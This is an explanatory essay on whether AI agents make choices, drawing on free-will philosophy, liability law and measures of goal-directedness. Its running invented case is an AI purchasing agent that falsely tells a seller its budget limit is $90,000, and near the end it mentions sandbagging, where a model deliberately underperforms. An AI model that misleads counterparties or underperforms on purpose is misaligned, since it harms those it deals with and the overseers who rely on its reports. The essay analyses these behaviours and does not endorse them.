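# Did the AI Choose It? Criteria for Free Choice in AI Systems and What They Mean for Responsibility, Liability and Oversight

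## What it means to say that an AI system chose

In the everyday sense, something chooses when it could do more than one thing and settles on one because of what it is trying to achieve. Philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI system does this, partly because people want the answer for different purposes. A lawyer needs to know whose act it was. A philosopher asks whether anyone deserves blame for it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, want to know what the system will do next.

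The systems in dispute are mostly AI agents, which are language models with tools and memory that can carry out a task in several steps. In philosophy, an agent is something that acts on goals and beliefs, and a product can be called an "AI agent" without being an agent in this sense.

### How a language model's output becomes an act

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The study found that". The model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. A sampling step then picks one token from this distribution. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces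 a marker that ends the output.

Whoever runs the model can usually control how much chance enters. Under greedy decoding the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input yields the same output every time. More often it draws at random, after a setting called temperature has reshaped the odds. If z(i) is the model's raw score for token i, its probability at temperature τ is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ),

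where the sum runs over all tokens j. At τ = 1 the odds of "participants" against "women" are 4 to 3. At τ = 0.5 they become 16 to 9, and at τ = 2 they shrink to about 1.15 to 1. That a model might have written something else on another run is therefore partly a fact about a dial.

The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's preferences among answers, which makes the preferred kind of answer much more probable. Developers also reward reasoning models for correct answers to math and coding problems, and these models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

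The model itself produces only text, but the application around it can turn that text into action. In Barolo's example, a user asks about today's weather in Vienna, and the model outputs a short structured request that names a weather function and a location. The application runs the function and appends the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. If the function sends emails or makes payments instead, the tokens the model outputs have consequences outside the computer. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) lists memory, along with tools and retrieval, as a building block of such systems. Memory carries information from earlier exchanges into later steps.

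People still usually supply the end goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action; the passenger names a destination and the vehicle works out how to get there. So the question of whether an AI agent chose what it did is usually about the means.

### The purchasing agent

In an invented case, a firm authorises an AI agent to pay up to $120,000 for software licences and instructs it to pay as little as possible. While exchanging messages with a seller, the agent falsely states that it cannot exceed $90,000. The seller accepts $90,000, which is $30,000 less than the firm was ready to pay.

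Nobody at the firm wrote the false sentence or asked for it, and the instruction did not forbid it. The model generated the figure from a distribution over possible next tokens, so on another run the message might have included a different sum or none. Did the agent choose to mislead the seller?

### Agency, responsibility and liability

That question can mean whether the system is an agent in the philosopher's sense, which here means that it sent the message because it represented the real limit, had a low price as its goal, and used the false figure to get there. Alignment researchers care because the answer changes what they should expect the system to do next. The sentence may have been a stock phrase of haggling that the model absorbed from its training text, in which case it may appear only in negotiations. If the system produced it as a means to a lower price, they should expect other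 means as well, such as an invented rival bid or a false deadline. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, raises the general question of what in the workings of these systems would allow an account of them in terms of beliefs and desires to hold up in situations unlike their training.

The question can also be about moral responsibility, that is, whether the system is a fitting target of praise or blame. This requires more than agency. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) observes that great apes plausibly have goals, options and control over what they do, yet largely lack the capacity for moral thought that blame requires. Someone who wants to blame the purchasing agent would have to show not only that it sought a low price but also that it could grasp what is wrong with misleading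 a seller.

The question may instead be about liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Lawyers can often answer this question without answering the others. Their difficulty, according to the explanatory text to the United Nations model law on automated contracting, is that it may be hard to trace an autonomous system's actions to the will of a particular party. Under the model law, which comes from the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, the system's action counts as that of the person who uses it, even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Such a rule makes the false message the firm's, and nobody has to find out what the AI model believed.

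The philosophical questions still arise in law, however. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, has separate headings for autonomy, causation, the "mental element" and legal personality. Some legal wrongs require a particular state of mind, so a court has to decide whose state of mind to consider. It cannot at present hold the system itself liable because AI has no legal status, as Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) notes in its coverage of the paper.

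### Free will in a system that computes

Saying that an AI system chose something raises the question of free will, which a computer seems unlikely to have. Determinism is the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* warns against confusing this with predictability, since a system can follow fixed laws and still be impossible to predict, as chaotic systems are. For example, a language model's input determines its output under greedy decoding, but the user may be unable to predict that output.

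Acting freely seems to require being able to do otherwise, but if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilism is the view that free will or moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), some compatibilists argue that determinism leaves people able to do otherwise, while others deny that freedom requires that ability. Almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a survey that List cites describe themselves as compatibilists. Randomness does little for freedom. A random draw between "$90,000" and "$100,000" gives the purchasing agent no more control over the figure than a fixed rule would.

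The debate also relies on the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for explaining and predicting a system's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and goals. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contrasts this with prediction from physics and prediction from design, such as predicting when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, one might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight, because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. Similarly, if we credit the purchasing agent with wanting a low price and believing that the seller does not know its real limit, we would naturally predict a bluff. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this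 strategy predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer, and he applies the strategy even to thermostats.

List sets a stricter test for agency than that, but he builds on the same idea to give three conditions for free will. He takes them to be jointly necessary and sufficient. The first is intentional agency, which means the system acts in a goal-directed way based on states such as beliefs and desires. The second is alternative possibilities, which means more than one course of action is open to it. The third is causal control, which means its beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does.

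Applied to people, these conditions give roughly the same results a judge would reach. An adult who signs a contract in ordinary circumstances meets all three, but a sleepwalker does not. The conditions require neither consciousness nor unpredictability, which matters for machines. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink at any restaurant, but he is still choosing. On this account, any free will belongs to the whole system, not to the computer on which it runs. List does not claim that any current system qualifies, and explaining how software could have real alternatives requires a separate argument about levels of description.

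In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) rejects the whole approach for language models. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an act and own it, which requires states that mean something to the system itself. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet argues that language models are similar, since their outputs have meaning because people interpret them, and a random pick from a learned distribution is no more a decision than the thermometer's reading is a judgement. The intentional stance helps people predict a system but leaves open whether the system has any beliefs.

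List and Keshet agree that choice does not rest on randomness and that there is no moral responsibility without free will. They disagree about what a successful explanation is evidence of. For List, if nobody can explain a system well without mentioning its goals, that is evidence that the goals are real, much as the success of theories that mention gravity is evidence for gravity. Keshet infers from the way the models work that they have no such goals. That inference seems too quick, because people have reasons even though a description of their neurons firing does not mention any. Keshet also describes training as predicting the next token in existing text, with no sampling involved. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which, as Barolo explains, the model generates its own answers, receives scores for them, and is changed so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Such training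 falls well short of commitment, but it uses the results of the model's own outputs, so "statistical regularities in language use" no longer fully describes it.

### The responsibility gap

Most of the legal and moral worry about AI agents goes back to an argument that predates them, made by Andreas Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, meaning a person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

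Machines that learn in use upset this division. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the elevator had been changing its own parameters to suit the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to be held justly responsible for.

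The purchasing agent fits the argument only loosely, because a language model does not ordinarily change its parameters from one negotiation to the next. Its behaviour is hard to predict for other reasons, several of which appear in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper that restates the gap for AI agents. The system prompt, the user's prompt, the model's own generated text, the tools and any other agents all affect what happens. The paper argues that users, developers and deployers each lack complete control. They do, but complete control is a demanding standard that no employer meets with a salesman. The firm in the example selected the agent, set its limit and wrote its instruction, and it could have had somebody read the messages before they went out. Matthias asks only for control "in a suitable sense", and there is a fair case that the firm had it.

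Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, although the gap differs between the two. A legislature can close a legal gap by making someone pay regardless of what they foresaw, but it cannot make that person blameworthy. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the later literature into fatalists, who hold that nothing can resolve the gap; deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the leftover uncertainty; and a middle group, with proposals such as forward-looking duties to put things right. For the purchasing agent, the deflationist view works better for compensation than for blame. The seller can claim against the firm, but it is harder to say who is to blame for the false statement that the seller relied on in agreeing to a price. The employee who typed "as little as possible" told no lie, and the engineers who trained the model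 had never heard of this seller.

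## Deciding whether the system must be explained as an agent

Deciding whether the purchasing agent chose to mislead the seller first requires specifying what "the purchasing agent" refers to. It could be the trained model, the model together with its instructions and tools, the character that speaks in the messages, the one copy that ran during this negotiation, or the firm and its software acting together. Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to another. The referent has to be settled before it makes sense to ask whether beliefs and goals explain what happened better than an account that leaves them out.

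### What the purchasing agent is

The trained model is a large file of numbers that many firms may use at once. The seller's sales software could be running on the same file, and then, if the model made the choice, it would have misled itself. That result is strange enough to make the model a poor candidate for the thing that chose, though it may still be the right place to look for knowledge. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make roughly this division, treating questions about representing the world as mainly about the language model and questions about dispositions to act as mainly about the chatbot that developers build on it.

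List's candidate for free will is the whole system, not the computer, which he compares to a brain. We say that a person has free will, not that the person's brain does, although the brain helps make choice possible. The purchasing agent's system has to include the instruction to pay as little as possible, because the goal of saving this firm money comes from that instruction. If the firm rewrites the instruction, the system therefore becomes a somewhat different agent for the purposes of this judgement, and old test results may no longer apply.

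Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist who also writes on the philosophy of AI, sees a chatbot as something like an actor. On this role-play view, talk of what the chatbot believes or wants describes the part it plays, not the underlying model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) illustrates how easily a model can be moved out of its usual part. In its experiments, researchers steered the language model Gemma 2 27B away from its "Assistant" persona. When told to act as a judge, the unsteered model introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI that could not give real legal advice, while the steered model answered, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft".

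If Shanahan is right, the false statement came from a character the model was playing, a hard-bargaining buyer, and was no more a lie than an actor's claim on stage to be poor. The comparison fails once the system can make payments, because those have effects outside the role-play, and this seller really did give up the licences for $90,000. The role-play view is still a useful warning about prediction, because the system's next action may depend on which character it is playing. A test of the polite assistant may therefore reveal little about how the system will act as a hard-bargaining buyer.

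A character that can change this easily also raises doubts about how long any one agent lasts. In a podcast interview, the physicist Sean Carroll pointed out to List that a user can change a language model's whole personality with a prompt. List replied that if a system is that volatile, "very short-lived time slices" may be the meaningful units of agency. That would disrupt how we ordinarily hold agents to account, because we blame people for what they did last year on the assumption that they are still the same people. The copy of the purchasing agent that sent the message may have stopped running when the deal closed. List does not think the problem is permanent, since some systems are more stable than others and some companies work hard on stability.

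The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that automated cars and weapons have significant forms of agency, but he thinks it is usually collaborative agency, in which the machine acts under the supervision and authority of people. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, applies this to chatbots. ChatGPT produces no text without a prompt, and van Lier argues that it produces meaningful text only with a user who can choose the prompt well and correct the result. On this view, the user and the model act as a single unit, so the firm is part of what misled the seller.

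List replies to Nyholm that a system that waits for a prompt can still make choices once it has one, much as a hibernating animal's agency is only dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. How well Nyholm's picture fits depends on how closely people supervise the system. It fits a firm whose employee approves each message far better than a firm that sets a limit and checks the invoice afterwards.

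For the purchasing agent, List's unit seems the best one to test, mainly because an investigator can run the same model with the same instructions and tools in a new negotiation, whereas the copy that sent the message is gone. This choice also weakens a common objection, which List mentions, that language models answer different users and prompts inconsistently and so cannot have stable beliefs. That problem is serious for the bare model, but less so for a model with a fixed set of instructions, which may behave quite consistently.

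### Dennett's criterion and List's revision

Dennett defines a system with beliefs and goals as one to which the intentional stance can be successfully applied. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that on this view a system needs neither consciousness nor intelligence to have beliefs and goals, and that very simple creatures can qualify.

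List expects many people to think this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He keeps Dennett's test but treats passing it only as evidence of agency. He compares this to holding a driving licence, which is good evidence of being able to drive but is not the same thing.

The difference would matter if someone examined how the system works. Suppose the purchasing agent bluffs convincingly in every trial, and an engineer then discovers that it takes its replies from a very long table of scripted answers. On a strict reading of Dennett's definition, the discovery changes nothing as long as the predictions remain accurate. List can say that the evidence of agency was good but misleading.

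For List to attribute free will to a system, viewing it as a choice-making agent must also be clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test. Saying that it turns on the heating below a set temperature is simpler than saying that it "believes" the room is colder than it "desires" and "chooses" to turn on the heating, and is just as informative.

List treats the chess computer the same way. It can be described as considering every legal move and picking the best according to an objective function, a formula that scores moves and so encodes the goal. It can also be described without goals, as a deterministic system whose states are board positions, with a rule that takes each position to exactly one next position. List concludes that ascribing free will to the computer would be an over-interpretation.

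The thermostat verdict is hard to dispute, but the chess one is less secure. A full table of the rule that takes each position to the next would have more entries than any computer could store. The obvious way to shorten it is to say "the highest-scoring move", which brings back the objective function. List concedes in a footnote that one might argue this.

Chai and Railton see less need for a cut-off. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, including representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, learning from unexpected results and doing all this without outside control. They count a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent if it maps the room and checks for dust, though its profile is low. List would probably group the vacuum cleaner with the thermostat. The disagreement is partly about purposes, because List needs a cut-off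 to decide when to speak of free will, while someone deciding how closely to watch a machine could do without one.

### Agents and devices

"Clearly superior" is still vague. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace it with a calculation. To describe a system as a device, in their terms, is to give a rule from its inputs to its outputs. To describe it as an agent is to give a goal and assume that the system acts more or less well to reach it. The observer works out how probable each kind of description makes the behaviour, then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the two kinds start out equally probable,

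P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

Here M(agent) is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the goals under consideration. M(device) is the corresponding average over input-output rules. The observer must fix the weights used in both averages in advance, which makes it harder to cheat by inventing a goal or rule that happens to fit. In the idealised version, a description n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), so a long rule tailored to the observations gets much less weight than a short one. The agent is assumed to take a best available action with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over different values of the error rate ε.

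By the same reasoning, a strong chess program would count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network merely reacts to the board, yet it can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical description and its description as an agent are about equally simple.

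They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only goals considered. A device could respond only to its own last move and what was in the cell ahead, but that still allows more than 100 trillion different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent.

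Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds in favour of an agent were even higher, at almost 100,000 to 1, so a long, inefficient pursuit of a goal can be better evidence of an agent than a short, perfect one. For a triangle that followed the walls, the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the path much better than any of the four goals, even though the triangle might seem to want to avoid the walls.

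Two of the trials show how much the result depends on which descriptions are compared. One triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device until the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal, and then it looked overwhelmingly like an agent. Another triangle moved at random for 100 steps and was rated 92% likely to be a device, although both kinds of description predicted its movements poorly. A verdict of "device" may therefore mean only that the researchers tested the wrong goals.

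Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and starting assumptions. This is closer to Dennett's view than to List's, but a realist can still use the number as a measure of the evidence that the system is an agent.

### Ten negotiations with the purchasing agent

Suppose an investigator runs the purchasing agent in ten varied negotiations and compares two explanations. One is that it seeks a lower price. The other is that it repeats bargaining phrases from its training text. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that what the system does in each negotiation has a probability of 0.8 if it seeks a lower price and 0.5 if it repeats phrases. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other, is

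(0.8 / 0.5)^10 = 1.6^10 ≈ 110.

If the investigator began with sceptical odds of 1 to 20 on price-seeking, the new odds are 110/20, or about 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of roughly 85%. With the even starting odds that Orseau and colleagues use, the new odds would be 110 to 1.

Ten ordinary negotiations would not produce numbers like these, because both explanations predict that the system will claim a small budget in all ten. The test needs negotiations in which the explanations predict different behavior. For example, one seller might give discounts only to customers with large budgets. A system that is seeking a low price should then overstate its limit, while a system that repeats stock phrases should keep saying that it cannot exceed $90,000.

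Another seller might have a fixed price that no message can change. This kind of trial fits a rival definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. If the system learns that bluffing has no effect on the price and bluffs anyway, that counts against calling it an agent. Kenton's definition is a good guide to which trials to run, and the Bayesian comparison can combine the results.

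But the figure of 110 depends on each negotiation adding independent evidence. If the ten sellers are really three kinds of seller under different names, the ratio is closer to 1.6^3, or about 4, and the sceptical investigator should still think phrase-repeating about five times as likely. Pooling the trials also assumes that the system being tested is the model with its instructions and tools, rather than any one running copy, since each negotiation may involve a new copy.

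A bigger worry is that "repeats bargaining phrases" is a weak rival explanation. A stronger one is that the system continues each conversation as a skilled negotiator's messages would usually continue, which is close to what many sceptics about language models have in mind. This explanation might give each observation a probability of 0.75. The likelihood ratio would then fall to (0.8 / 0.75)^10, or about 1.9, so ten negotiations should barely change anyone's view.

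### The stochastic parrot objection

The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues gave this scepticism its name in 2021 when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it combines pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no beliefs because, fundamentally, it only predicts sequences of words. It may contain knowledge, but so does an encyclopedia, and people are speaking figuratively when they say that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi was.

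Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's purpose with how it achieves it. An investor who cares only about her returns still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, tracking what is true may be a good way to predict the next word. For instance, tracking what a skilled buyer can really spend and what the seller has found out helps a model continue the buyer's messages. The stronger rival explanation may therefore reintroduce beliefs and goals, much as the shortened chess rule did.

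The reply shows only that language models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that accurate beliefs sometimes don't help a system, and that sometimes it does better without any. They call the question largely empirical, but their own attempt to settle it went badly. They used probes, small classifiers trained to detect some property from a model's internal activity. One existing method trains a probe on pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. The pairs aren't labelled to show which sentence is true, but the probe has to give confident and consistent answers, so that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to about 1.

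When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this method for the model LLaMA 30b, their probes met the training requirement almost perfectly but distinguished true sentences from false ones with only 50% to 57% accuracy, close to chance. Most had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a consistency check cannot be enough, because many other properties also pass it, such as being both true and commonly believed.

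Even an accurate probe might not have found a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle does not believe them or use them when he buys shares. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. It should track the truth (accuracy), guide what the model does (use), fit together logically with other such states (coherence) and work the same way across subjects (uniformity).

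More recent results are more favorable to the view that language models have beliefs. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) tested models against all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and their behavior changed reliably when their internal activity was altered along the directions the probes had found. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity held when the probes were trained on diverse data.

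Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, the researchers could determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In another experiment, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The model played those games just as well as the others. It is hard to see how it could have done this by repeating sequences it had seen.

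The parrot argument also seems to prove too much, since human thought involves a good deal of statistical learning too. Another reply is that models have abilities nobody trained for directly, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. This seems weaker evidence than the Othello board, because an ability can be surprising without involving any representation of the world. Overall, the parrot argument fails if it rests on the training task alone. This leaves a narrower question about the purchasing agent, which is whether the model represents the real limit of $120,000 while it writes that the limit is $90,000.

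### Does it want a lower price?

The evidence for desires is weaker. A single question can reveal what a model represents, but a goal can be identified only from behaviour across many situations. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the crucial issue is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that promoting a goal best explains them. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but the data inconclusive. That gives the investigator reason to begin with sceptical odds and to vary the situation as much as possible across trials.

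Lederman and Mahowald approach the question through meaning. They defend, up to a point, the idea that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on content without creating any. Even a new sentence, they argue, can inherit its meaning from the human text it draws on. The idea is harder to defend when a model's words seem to refer to something that no human text has referred to. These cases are easy to explain if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, because it could have intended to refer to that thing. Interpretationists can accept this explanation.

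Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. They conclude that the outputs are literally meaningless, however sensible they look. An interpretationist will object that the second premise assumes what is in dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that explaining a system's behaviour well by crediting it with intentions does not show that it has any, a view Keshet shares.

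If they are right, the message to the seller had no literal meaning, so it wasn't false. That would matter a great deal for whether the purchasing agent lied. It matters less for the ten negotiations, which test whether the system reliably sends whatever text lowers the price. Text can lead a seller to lower the price whether or not the system means anything by it.

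## Measuring how strongly behaviour is directed at a goal

If the purchasing agent does seek a low price, it might do so single-mindedly or only now and then. "How strongly" can mean how well the goal accounts for the system's choices, or how much of its ability the system puts into reaching the goal. These can differ, since a clumsy negotiator may try as hard as it can and still make choices that look almost random, while a brilliant one may get decent prices without trying very hard. Researchers have proposed a measure for each.

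### How well a goal predicts the choices

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on Dennett's criterion. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much a suspected goal helps us predict what a system does. Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and then moves left or right.

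An investigator first writes down the suspected goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The next step is to predict how something with that goal would behave. Assuming perfect play would be too strict, since a mouse with a blocked nose may still be after the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole family of model policies, one for each level of success that is possible at U. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) Each model policy is as random as its level of success allows, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does at U. The score of the mouse's actual policy π is

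MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ],

where the maximum is over the model policies π′. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, Pa_D is the information on which each decision depends, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and E_π averages over what the system actually does. In other words, the score is how much better the best-fitting model policy predicts the choices than a guess that treats every option as equally likely.

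With logarithms to base 2, the score comes out in bits. If there is one choice between two options and the system takes the option that serves the goal with probability p, the formula reduces to

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 50% of the time scores 0 bits. At 80% it scores 1 − 0.26 − 0.46, or about 0.28 bits, which is little more than a quarter of the 1 bit it scores at 100%. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for 80% and 100% are 0.19 and 0.69.)

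Suppose the purchasing agent faces ten sellers. Five give discounts to customers with small budgets and five to customers with large ones, and the system can claim either kind of budget in each negotiation. If it makes the claim that lowers the price in eight of the ten, it scores 0.28 bits per negotiation. If it always says that it cannot exceed $90,000, it lowers the price five times and scores 0, as it should. But if all ten sellers favour small budgets, the same statement scores 1 bit per negotiation. The method of Orseau and colleagues compares the goal with mechanical rules, but MEG compares it only with chance, so an investigator using MEG has to choose sellers who would expose a mechanical rule.

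The measure also gives the maximum score to a system that always fails. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as that of a mouse that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and mention that the score could be made negative when a system does worse than chance. Because frequent failure also raises the score, a purchasing agent that tossed a coin would score at least 0.28 in about 11% of such ten-seller trials, by being right at least eight times or at most twice. A score of 0.28 from ten negotiations is therefore weak evidence.

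The measure's other properties are more appealing. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, because each decision can provide more evidence of the goal. A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, such as getting a lower price from a seller whose price is fixed.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a maximal score, because its goal can be described as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. For the purchasing agent, the outcome should be the price the firm pays. If the system is really trying to end conversations quickly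 and nobody records their length, the score may be misleadingly low.

They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. The more random moves they mixed into the best policy, the lower it scored. They then made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the stated goal fell, because when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. Similarly, if sellers give everybody a discount, the low prices a purchasing agent gets are weak evidence that it is aiming for them.

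### How much of its ability the system uses

A low MEG score may only mean that the system is bad at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want to separate ability from effort, so they define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their measure is

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of ability − random return),

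where "return" is how well the system does at the task on average. Suppose the purchasing agent saves the firm $20,000 per deal. Messages chosen at random would save $5,000, and the agent would save $25,000 if it made full use of its ability. Then

GD = (20,000 − 5,000) / (25,000 − 5,000) = 0.75.

A score of 1 means that the system performs as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are limited. A score of 0 means that it performs no better than random, and a score above 1 means that the estimate of its ability was too low.

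The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose a weak purchasing agent finds the price-lowering message 60% of the time, the best it can do, while a strong one finds it 80% of the time but could manage 100%. With two options and a random success rate of 50%, the weak agent scores 0.03 bits of MEG and the strong one 0.28, but the weak agent's ratio is 1 and the strong one's is 0.6. MEG is better when we don't yet know whether the system was pursuing a low price at all. The ratio takes the goal as given, so it is more useful when the firm knows what it asked for and suspects that the system is deliberately performing below its ability.

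An agent can score below 1 because it holds back for good reason. If the purchasing agent could save another $5,000 by lying but won't, its score of 0.75 reflects restraint. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud. A perfect score could therefore be a bad sign if it comes from a system that ignores every reason to stop.

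### Stacking blocks and managing stock

Calculating the ratio requires knowing how well the system could have done, which is hard to measure. Everitt and colleagues estimate this by splitting a task into subtasks, testing the system on each one separately, and simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every subtask as well as it did in isolation.

The researchers gave the models text descriptions of three, four or five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, with a typical error of about 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To find out what a model was capable of, the researchers asked it in a separate test to estimate one block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a model that made errors of that size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In another task, the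 model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers that were as equal as possible. A third task was to build those towers while the software replaced some of the model's actions with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. A fourth combined all these demands.

The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The clearest sign of this shortfall was that every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was only a step towards building a tower. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a suboptimal tower without taking them.

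Everitt and colleagues checked whether the models were just losing track in longer texts. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse, but encouragement did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the ratio measures a lasting property of a model, though four tasks with the same blocks are a narrow basis for that conclusion.

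It is less clear that the property is effort. The method assumes that the model sees how the subtasks fit together, but on three of the four tasks the researchers had to hint that the first arrangement it thought of might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures each block only once could be pursuing that goal strongly instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt.

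*GDM paper*, a commentary on the discussion site GreaterWrong, objects that the best models were close to the test's maximum score from the start. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95%, and even GPT-4 scored above 70%. With so little room for improvement, the test cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed. The commentary also notes that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, which a negotiation may not. It does describe the test as useful for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, since an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign.

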